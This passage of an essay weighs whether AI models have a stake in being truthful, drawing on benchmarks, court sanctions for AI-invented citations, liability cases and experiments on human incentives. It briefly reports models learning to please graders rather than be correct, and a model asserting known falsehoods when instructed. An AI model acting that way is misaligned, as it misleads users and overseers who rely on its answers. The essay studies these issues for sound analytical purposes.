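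People who answer for their mistakes usually have to explain what happened and accept a penalty, but a confession requires only the explanation. The lack of a penalty makes the model's explanation more honest, but it also means the confession gives the model no incentive to do better next time. OpenAI presents the method as a way to monitor misbehaviour, not to prevent it.

The same parameters produce the answer and the confession, so training one could still affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small set of extra parameters that stay off while the model writes its answer. The paper cites Li and colleagues, who found that training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also made them more likely to admit hidden goals.

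### Which scoring aims at truth?

The fourth test of a functional stake is whether a system tracks correctness or the scorer's approval. Training comes closest to rewarding correctness when the reward depends on a recorded fact that the model can't influence, as with a settled forecast or a maths problem with a reliable answer key. With partial checks, such as a few tests of a program, training rewards correctness only in what the checks cover. Shapira and colleagues regard a bias in a supposedly objective check as a design mistake that a developer can correct. When the reward comes from people's preferences, training rewards approval, and the reward is working as the developer designed it even when it favours a pleasing falsehood.

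But even with a perfect answer key, a model may be trying to please the grader rather than to be right, since both aims earn the same score. They lead to different behaviour only when the model believes that the grader wants something other than the truth. In the experiment on o3, further training made the model more inclined to try to please the grader, even though that training rewarded capabilities and not flattery. To find out whether a model cares about being correct, a developer therefore has to test it where it expects a wrong answer to score better.

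## Errors in deployed models and who pays for them

Outsiders rarely know which rewards a company used to train a released model, but they can count the model's mistakes. OpenAI lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, which makes the two a useful first comparison. Kalai and colleagues reported that, in OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and o4-mini on 1%.

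The newer model's extra caution led to 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would give it the higher score. But only 46% of the answers it gave were right, so with a penalty of 1 point it would score slightly below a model that never answers.

GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to know more than o4-mini. When it was told to guess in the later prompting experiment, it almost stopped abstaining, and its shares of right and wrong answers came within about two percentage points of o4-mini's. The models differed mostly in how often they answered, and a short instruction could reverse that change.

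SimpleQA consists of hard questions chosen for a test. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives figures for the kinds of questions users ask, with models able to search the web. GPT-5-thinking replaced o3, and gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
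| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

Both successors made fewer errors but also gave users fewer correct claims per reply. For gpt-5-main, correct claims fell by about 13%, so some of the drop in its errors may come from saying less.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

These models are more than a year old. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives more recent results on factual recall in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero, so the net score runs from −100 to 100.

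Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of its test in November 2025 and reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0. By spring 2026, the top score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and shortly before the October revision it was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. The revised test has different questions, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Most models score lower on the revised test, though Claude Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised ranking with 54.

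A net score can rise because a model knows more or because it declines more of the questions it can't answer, and the published figures are enough to separate the two. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the revised questions right and had a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a "hallucination rate" of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. Given its net score, it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

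| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | about −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | about 17 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't have the right answer it usually gives a wrong one, while Gemini 4 Carbon usually declines to answer. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are fairly close. If an error does nine times as much harm, Fable 5.1 would be far worse than a model that never answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon would still be worth asking. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is much better than those of the four leading models of 2025 on SimpleQA at the same penalty, although the questions were different.

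The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues explain why this can be easy for a small model. A model with no Māori can decline all questions in Māori, but a model with a little has to work out whether it has enough to answer each one.

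A newer version of a model can be less cautious than the previous one. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it can't look anything up. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. It is also more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knows to be false when a developer instructs it to and it judges the harm to be low.

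### Why a new release is not an experiment

Falling error rates are consistent with penalties for confident errors working, but they don't establish it. A company changes many things between releases, and several of those changes reduce errors without any penalty.

The effect of web search is the easiest to measure. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports error rates from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models on FActScore, a test that checks the individual claims in biographies. With search turned on, the rates for five of those models range from 1.0% to 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Search can therefore make as much difference as several generations of training, without changing the model's parameters. But legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a study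 by Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Recent announcements describe many changes at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* calls the model "a significant step up on factuality and coding", but Terra also reasons about images in more detail, controls a computer better and writes more clearly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes models that are better at coding, reasoning and vision, and run up to 30% faster. If Fable 5.2 makes fewer factual errors than Fable 5.1, any of the changes behind these improvements might be the cause.

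To isolate the effect of penalising errors, a company would have to train two copies of a model on the same data with the same tools, penalise errors in only one, and publish both sets of results. The experiments with TruthRL and Reinforced Hesitation did this with small models. The SimpleQA comparison is more suggestive than most because accuracy barely changed while abstention rose by 51 percentage points, as one would expect if the incentives had changed. But a model trained to imitate cautious answers could show the same pattern, and Kalai and colleagues don't attribute the difference to any particular change in training.

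### Who pays for an invented citation

When a deployed model gives a wrong answer, the first person harmed is usually whoever believed it. Court rulings are the best record of what happens next, because judges write down who made the mistake and what consequences they faced.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. It includes *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer relied on ten cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. According to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. It had grown by about five decisions a day since late December.

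Cases involving lawyers are also increasing, not just those involving people who represent themselves. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Law360 Canada reports a similar rise in Canada, from 7 decisions in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026.

These numbers rose while models were becoming more accurate. The number of false citations that reach a judge depends on how many people use AI, how often it errs and how often they fail to check its output. If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of errors rises by half. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at spotting false citations. More reliable models may lead lawyers to check less often, since a lawyer who has found twenty citations in order may not check the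 next one, but the counts don't show whether this happens.

In 28 of the 50 latest entries in a May 2026 version of Charlotin's database, a person without a lawyer had submitted the material at issue. Most of these people got a warning, and the database records no financial penalty for any of them. Lawyers had submitted it in 18, and in half of those they had to pay between $1,000 and $17,200. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a larger penalty. A court ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 towards the other side's fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the attorney incompetent to practise law.

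Officials appear in the database too. The Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a lower court's order, after the prosecutor and the order had both relied on invented or misrepresented cases. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it rested on authorities that did not exist, so the winning party lost the award because someone else had failed to check.

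In these cases, the courts treat the model much as they would a bad reference book. They hold the person who signs a document responsible for it, as they did with Hancock in Minnesota, and the company that built the model isn't a party.

### When the company pays

A few claimants have brought claims directly against companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

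Developers have been harder to hold liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. The court relied partly on the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim, and partly on OpenAI's warnings to users that ChatGPT can be wrong. A company facing liability can therefore add a warning and leave the error rate unchanged, an option that a model in training lacks.

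In another dispute, the activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in 2025 because its AI had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled within months and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. The two sides said that Meta had made its AI more accurate since they began talking. Their statement suggests that a lawsuit can lead to a better model, but outsiders can't check how much of the improvement this one caused, and a settlement sets no precedent.

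Lawsuits like these need an identifiable victim with a provable loss. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) were more concerned about errors that harm nobody in particular. They use the term *careless speech* for plausible replies with subtle inaccuracies, misleading references or one-sided information. Each is too minor to sue over, but together they degrade shared knowledge. They found that duties of truthfulness in European law mostly bind particular professions, sectors and public bodies. They proposed a wider duty on developers to build models that tell the truth. An open public process would determine what that duty requires, so that companies would not decide what counts as true.

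In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system caused harm. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. Someone who loses only money or reputation because of a false answer can't claim under it, and careless speech rarely causes the kinds of harm it covers.

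A strict duty could also encourage developers to make their models answer less often, if they had to pay for every false statement and lost nothing when a model declined to answer. Heavy penalties in training create the same incentive, and some models trained with them stopped answering altogether. Competition would limit how far developers went, since users can leave a model that won't help them.

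### How the cost gets back to a model

An error that harms a user or a lawyer can change the model only if the developer learns of the harm or suffers a loss from it, and then responds.

User complaints are the most direct way for a deployed model's errors to affect later training. Engadget's *ChatGPT's new default model is more factual and better at personalization* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor in internal testing, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) also have sections on performance in cases flagged by users. OpenAI thus uses complaints about one model to help test a later one, and a poor result gives it a reason to change the training.

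Comparing a new model with an old one on conversations that users flagged can overstate the improvement, because some of the old model's errors were bad luck and even it would do better on a second attempt. A fair comparison has to run both models afresh on the same conversations. A more serious problem is that users can flag only the errors they notice. The most persuasive falsehoods are the least likely to draw complaints, so training on complaints could remove the obvious errors and leave the persuasive ones in place.

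Court sanctions are less likely to affect the developer. A fined lawyer may cancel a subscription or warn colleagues, and if enough lawyers do so, the developer loses money. But the court record often doesn't identify the product, so the developer may never learn that its model made the error. Of the 50 entries in Charlotin's database, only four name a product, and one of those lists it as "Claude or ChatGPT".

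A developer can respond quickly once it learns of a model's errors. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced an update to make an already released model "more reliable with facts". Although the model kept its name, it would be more accurate to say that OpenAI learned from the mistakes than that GPT-5.6 Sol did, because OpenAI's staff decided which errors mattered and how to reduce them.

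A carmaker that redesigns its brakes after a series of lawsuits has a stake in safe brakes. Next year's car will stop sooner, but the car itself has nothing to lose. By analogy, when a developer retrains a model to correct its errors, the stake belongs to the developer. The developer can lose customers, money and its reputation, and it can foresee those losses and act before they happen. It can also decide that an error rate is acceptable because a more cautious model would be less useful, in which case other people continue to bear the consequences of the model's errors.

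Unlike a car's brakes, a language model does something that resembles weighing up whether to act, in its case whether to answer, and repeated rounds of complaint and retraining might shape how it does so. A line of animals is therefore a better comparison. A deer killed by a wolf it failed to notice can't learn from the mistake, but over many generations such deaths leave deer that startle at a rustle in the grass. Each living deer has a stake in noticing wolves, even though the species has none of its own, and the deer's alertness is a product of losses that other deer suffered.

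Successive versions of a model could work in the same way, and they meet the consequence test in the sense that one version's errors affect what a later version does. This gives only weak reasons to expect that any version has acquired the deer's kind of alertness. Predators test every deer directly, whereas the public consequences of an error reach a model late, in small part, and only after a company has decided how to respond. The company may add a search tool, a filter or a warning label, each of which can reduce the harm to users while leaving the model just as likely to guess.

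## What payment and accountability do to human truthfulness

Courts fine lawyers who file invented citations partly because they expect people to be more careful when mistakes carry a penalty. The idea of a functional stake relies on the same expectation, which experiments on people support only in part. Payment can make people's answers more accurate, but explaining the terms of payment can make them less truthful. People who know they will have to justify an opinion sometimes adopt the one their audience already holds.

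### Explaining a proper scoring rule

If forecasters are paid money according to their Brier score, honest reporting is the best strategy only for risk-neutral people. Economists avoid this problem with the *binarized scoring rule*, which fixes the prize and uses the score to set the chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers winning to losing then does best by reporting honestly, however risk-averse they are. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule on undergraduates in Pittsburgh in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*.

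Each participant saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen, along with the chance that the red one had been chosen, such as 80%. The first task was to report that chance. A participant who reported q won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the chosen urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. In both cases, this probability is 1 minus the Brier score. When the true chance was 80%, reporting 80% gave an 84% chance of winning overall, and reporting 70% gave 83%.

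Danz and colleagues told all participants that their most accurate guess gave them the best chance of winning the prize, but varied how much else they knew about the payment. Each group had about 60 people, and any report that differed from the probability shown on the screen counted as false.

| What participants knew about the payment | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the chance was not 50% |
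|---|---|---|
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| The chance of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator to combine the two cases | 32.5% | 39.8% |

People who could see what each report would earn were about twice as likely to misreport a number they had been shown. When the chance was not 50%, more than half of their false reports moved towards 50%. Moving from 80% to 70% reduces the overall chance of winning, but it is tempting because it raises the chance from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. The red urn is four times as likely, so the smaller loss outweighs the larger gain. The calculator probably helped by showing this. Other participants seem to have wanted insurance, and some wrote afterwards that reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

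Another group started without the figures and learned after each round what their reports had earned. The share of their reports that were false rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two. Seeing what they earned made them less truthful, even though the reward was designed to favour the truth.

Every group in the experiment could win the same prize, so the comparison is between explaining the payment and not explaining it. The experiment doesn't show that payment itself makes people less truthful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people reported more accurate beliefs when paid under proper scoring rules than when unpaid.

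The distortion can be large enough to change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women. When they left out the figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original, but this difference disappeared when they showed the figures.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This checked the analysis but did not test whether new participants would behave the same way. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives of a different payment method also increased false reports. This happened because people misunderstood the incentives, even though they spent just as long on the task. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson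 (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed many such tests and concluded that the most popular ways of paying people to report their beliefs honestly discourage them from doing so.

### Paying for right answers

A simpler scheme is to pay people for each correct answer. Political scientists have used it to find out whether people believe what they say in surveys. Supporters of the US president's party tend to describe the economy more favourably than the party's opponents do, even on questions that official statistics settle.

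In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) asked 618 Americans five factual questions about the economy in 2004 and another 1,511 five questions in 2008, both during George W. Bush's presidency. Some people earned $1 or $2 for each right answer. In 2008, another group earned nothing extra but read a message saying it was really important to answer as accurately as possible.

Prior and colleagues measured bias as the share of errors that favored a person's own party minus the share that didn't. Across the two surveys, payment cut this bias from 11.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

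| Group in 2008 | Errors that suited their party | Right | Errors that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 38.3% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Request for accuracy | 34.9% | 33.5% | 31.6% |
| $2 per right answer | 34.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% |

The request reduced bias as much as the money did, but it made people's mistakes less one-sided while hardly increasing how often they were right. Payment improved accuracy somewhat more, raising the share of right answers from 32.3% to 36.5% across the two surveys. Neither affected people who knew little about politics, presumably because they had no better answer to give.

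In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid people for right answers and, in some cases, a smaller amount for "don't know". The smaller payment resembles the partial credit for abstaining that Kalai and colleagues propose for models. Paying only for right answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half, and paying for "don't know" as well shrank it by about 80%. So some of the partisan answers came from people who were aware that they didn't know.

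Later research suggests that effects this large are unusual. PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports Matthew Graham's reanalysis of 44 studies that used payments, requests for honesty and other techniques. On average, the gap between the parties fell from 19% of the answer scale to 14%, so most of the disagreement remained even when people had a reason to be accurate.

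Prior knowledge probably explains some of the variation in how much payment helps. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans in which paying for correct judgements of news headlines reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became readier to accept true news that suited the other party. But Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, used claims people had not seen before and found that payment had little effect. Someone who has never heard a claim may sincerely guess that it is true because it fits her politics, and paying her to report her honest belief won't change that guess.

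The latest evidence comes from surveys before and after the 2024 presidential election. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, and about 1,000 again in March 2025, to forecast inflation over the coming year. The researchers promised some a fixed $4 a year later and others up to $10, depending on their accuracy. Without the accuracy payment, Democrats' average forecast rose from 1.7% under President Biden to 11.6% under President Trump, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%, a forecast of falling prices. The accuracy payment reduced the gap between the parties' forecasts by about 70%.

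Graham studied the same election and, PsyPost reports, reached a different conclusion. He found that the parties' supporters suddenly swapped views on the economy mostly because their judgements had really changed, not because they were exaggerating. The two results may be compatible. People asked how the economy is doing give an overall judgement, which can honestly change when the government does, but few people can have seriously expected 12% inflation or falling prices.

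These experiments complicate using people as the standard for the carry-over test, which tests whether care about being correct persists when nobody is scoring. Many partisans could have given a less biased answer but did so only when someone paid them or asked them to be accurate. Valuing accuracy more may not make people more accurate either. *Increasing accuracy motivations using moral reframing does not reduce Republicans' belief in false news* describes an experiment on 2,009 conservative Republicans, who read that accuracy was part of conservative values such as patriotism. They then said they valued accuracy more, but they were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

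Payment can also reduce accuracy when it rewards something else. In the headline experiments, participants were less accurate at judging what was true when they were paid to identify news that their political allies would like.

### Do larger stakes help?

*Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested stakes much larger than a dollar or two. The study gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems known to mislead people, for example because an intuitive answer is wrong or an irrelevant number affects their estimates. Some students could earn more than a month's income. They took about 40% longer than those offered ordinary payments, but their answers were only slightly better, if at all.

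The students passed the scale test on effort but mostly failed it on results. They clearly cared about the money, but this didn't help them identify which of their intuitions was wrong. Someone who is confident in a wrong answer may spend the extra time checking it the same way as before.

Prediction markets allow a similar comparison outside the laboratory. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast of its probability. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared TradeSports, where people bet real money, with NewsFutures, which used play money, on American football games in the 2003–2004 season. The play-money market predicted the games just as well, and both markets did better than nearly all individuals. Siemroth recounts that the researchers entered the two sets of prices in a forecasting contest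 with a quadratic scoring rule, where the prices came 6th and 8th out of almost 2,000 entrants.

The researchers suggest that two effects cancelled out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but anyone with enough money can place a large bet. Traders in a play-money market get rich mainly by being right, so those with the best records have the most influence on the price. If so, the play-money market did well because of how it weighted opinions, and its individual traders may have been less careful.

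The result may not extend far beyond sport, where information is plentiful and fans enjoy looking for it. Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets* that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for non-sports events.

All these payments require someone to establish the right answer. For questions where nobody can, economists have designed schemes that reward people according to how their answers compare with other people's. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 of them. In many, each person does best by telling the truth as long as the others do too, but Lehmann found little evidence, most of it weak, that the schemes make people more truthful in practice.

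### Having to justify an opinion

Accountability adds an audience that can ask for reasons. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the experiments on how this affects judgement. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to explain their decisions to someone and tell the others that their answers are confidential.

According to the review, accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically under rather narrow conditions. They have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and without knowing the audience's views. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, interested in accuracy and entitled to ask. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock called the useful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience" and said that most other kinds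 don't improve judgement.

Each condition removes an easier way to satisfy the audience. People who know the audience's views can avoid a difficult conversation by agreeing. If they have already committed to an opinion, they tend to look for arguments to defend it. Only people who don't know which objections to expect have much reason to think of them all in advance.

*Do the Right Thing* studied accountability in professionals rather than the usual student samples. In the experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the colleagues they answered to.

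Even the extra thought that accountability produces can make judgments worse. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger (1989), people predicted students' grades from a few useful facts mixed with irrelevant ones. Those who expected to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant facts more weight, perhaps because they wanted to show that they had considered everything.

People can be held accountable for how they reached a judgement or for how it turned out. Laboratory research had mostly favoured accountability for process, since people judged on results may become anxious or defend a failing decision. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that Tetlock helped to lead, compared the two in a ten-month tournament, randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither.

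All the accountable groups forecast better than the group with no accountability. Forecasters accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning, and their lead grew over the ten months. But those accountable for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, which helped people who read their explanations.

The tournament results conflict with the earlier research less than they seem to. A forecaster can flatter a supervisor, but that won't change the result of an election. Forecasters also answered many questions, so one unlucky outcome mattered little, whereas a manager whose reputation depends on a single project has much more reason to defend it. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary jobs. Hall (2015) reviewed research on accountability at work and called the field still nascent.

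### Feedback and reputation

Weather forecasters are the usual example of well-calibrated professionals. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that when forecasters at the US National Weather Service in Chicago gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. The forecasters did about as well at most other probabilities. They made similar forecasts every day and soon learned whether they were right.

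Doctors in a study from the same period did much worse. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, asked doctors to estimate the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, then compared the estimates with X-rays. When doctors put the chance at nearly 90%, only about a fifth of the patients had pneumonia. A doctor who treats a cough as pneumonia may never find out that it wasn't, because the patient recovers either way.

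Political experts get poor feedback, since their predictions are often vague and take years to settle. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected precise forecasts from 284 experts. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. Many experts explained their failures away, for example by saying they had been almost right or wrong only about the timing.

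These differences may not all be due to feedback. Weather forecasters also have computer models to guide them, and doctors may exaggerate the chance of pneumonia to be safe, because missing a case is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray. The comparison makes it plausible that prompt feedback improves calibration, but only an experiment that gave similar people different feedback could establish it.

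Reputation depends on what an audience notices, which may not be accuracy. Tetlock found that the experts journalists consulted most often were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the others. A bold prediction makes a better interview than a careful one, and few viewers check it later.

Weather forecasts show the same effect when the forecaster depends on viewers. Silver (2012), in *The Signal and the Noise*, reports that when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. People complain about unexpected rain but rarely mind an unexpectedly dry afternoon, so the company had a reason to exaggerate small chances of rain, and it had enough feedback to know it was doing so.

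### People and trained models compared

The table sets these results beside those for models on the four tests that don't involve answering to others.

| Test | People | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | The person who made the mistake can learn from it, if she finds out | The mistake can change a later version, while the released one usually stays the same |
| Scale | Higher stakes produce more effort but often little more accuracy | Most models respond weakly to a stated penalty, though training can strengthen the response |
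| Carry-over | Many people give biased answers until someone pays or asks for accuracy | Better calibration partly carries over to unfamiliar subjects |
| Target | People tend to agree with an audience whose views they know | Training favours whatever the grader accepts |

People have an advantage on the consequence test because they can learn from very few experiences. One sanction is probably enough to make most lawyers check their citations, and many start checking after reading about someone else's sanction. By contrast, Damani and colleagues scored 640,000 attempts in their experiment. A weather forecaster who made two forecasts a day would need almost 900 years to receive as many scores. The model needs many scores because the algorithm changes it only slightly each time, but the resulting habit may be more reliable than one a person forms after a few bad experiences.

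People can foresee a penalty they have never experienced, which is mostly useful. But the students in Pittsburgh misreported because they could foresee the payment for each report, and those who knew only that honesty was best reported more truthfully. During ordinary calibration training, nobody shows the model the scoring formula, so it can't hedge as the students did. The experiment on o3 suggests that a model that has learned what its graders reward could.

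Rewards fail in some of the same ways for people and models. Because the Brier score barely penalises small errors, both can settle for reporting probabilities that are slightly wrong. Paying people who knew little about politics didn't make them better informed, and a model trained with explicit confidence targets was still far too confident about obscure facts. People who know their audience's views tend to adopt them, much as a model trained on people's approval becomes sycophantic.

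Unequal penalties also push both people and models towards the mistake that is penalised less. The Weather Channel forecast too much rain for much the same reason that a model penalised heavily for wrong answers says "I don't know" to questions it could answer. The mistake that draws the heavier penalty can also change. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, critics blamed American intelligence agencies for failing to connect the available evidence. Within a few years, they blamed the same agencies for connecting too much of it and wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

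Reputation has no close equivalent in training. Hancock's invented citations came up in one lawsuit, but they could affect how universities, journalists and other courts treat his work for years. People know this, so they have a reason to be careful even where nobody has ever penalised them. A model's reputation can suffer in the same way, and users may stop trusting everything that carries its name, but that alone doesn't make the released model more careful with its next user.

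## Does accountability need someone who can lose something?

Fines and public embarrassment can hold lawyers and experts accountable because these people have money and reputations to lose. Training also penalises a model's errors, which changes what the model does. Some philosophers argue that this isn't accountability, because nothing in the process is bad for the model. If they are right, training could make a model extremely careful without making it accountable for anything it says.

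### Why a training penalty may not be a sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, ask whether an AI system can *assert* something, meaning put it forward as true. Producing a sentence isn't enough to assert it. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give the example of a person who says "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" just to test a microphone.

Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people who deal with it can sanction it. They think a model fresh from pretraining fails the first requirement, but that training for correctness, or for agreement with supplied sources, may be enough to meet it. The second requirement comes from their view that assertion is a social practice whose norms, such as not stating what one has no grounds for, apply only to speakers whom others can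 sanction for breaking them.

On Butlin and Viebahn's account, a sanction involves a loss of credibility. Listeners have to keep track of how credible the speaker is, the speaker has to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility has to be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to their credibility, because people's ratings shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn argue that losing credibility is not bad for any current chatbot.

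In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr quotes a passage arguing that training penalties don't count as sanctions for LaMDA and Sparrow, chatbots from Google and DeepMind. According to the passage, people can mark down the chatbots' outputs, deduct credibility and feed the result back into training, but nothing can be good or bad for the chatbots because they have no "interests of their own". If so, deducting 20 points for an error instead of 1 brings a model no closer to being sanctioned.

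Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button that users press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Users track its credibility and the thermometer responds, but it would be odd to say they had punished it. Cursor's retraining of Composer on users' reactions works much the same way, on a far larger scale. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings.

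People who work with AI often share the intuition that accountability needs someone who can lose something. One person interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail". The paper also claims that AI systems can't learn from sanctions. That claim is too strong if retraining counts as learning, but Butlin and Viebahn's argument doesn't depend on it, since the thermometer in their example does improve.

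Another difficulty, raised in *Beyond Personhood* (2024), is that holding someone responsible usually involves a penalty meant to change their later behavior, and "improving" a model does this only in a trivial sense. When a model is already as good as it can be and still causes harm, there is nothing left to improve. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in 1% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence. Such an error gives the developer no reason to retrain the model, but the person who relied on the answer may still want someone to be held responsible.

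### A model that can lose its permissions

A developer could try to answer these objections by giving a model more to lose. Suppose a court lets a model file lists of legal citations under a permanent registration number. The model remembers its earlier work, including every citation that was wrong, and anyone can read its record. If fewer than 1 in 500 of its citations are wrong, it can file them without review. Above that rate, a clerk must approve each list, and above 1 in 100, the model may only suggest search terms. It can regain its permissions through accurate work.

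This registered model differs from most deployed models because its mistakes affect the system that made them. It can read about those mistakes before it files the next list, whereas an ordinary training score is never shown to the model. Its credibility is public, so it meets Butlin and Viebahn's condition that listeners keep track of credibility. The court could test whether the model is sensitive to its credibility by seeing whether it checks citations more thoroughly when its error rate approaches 1 in 500. The court shouldn't assume that it would, since most models respond weakly to penalties stated in a prompt.

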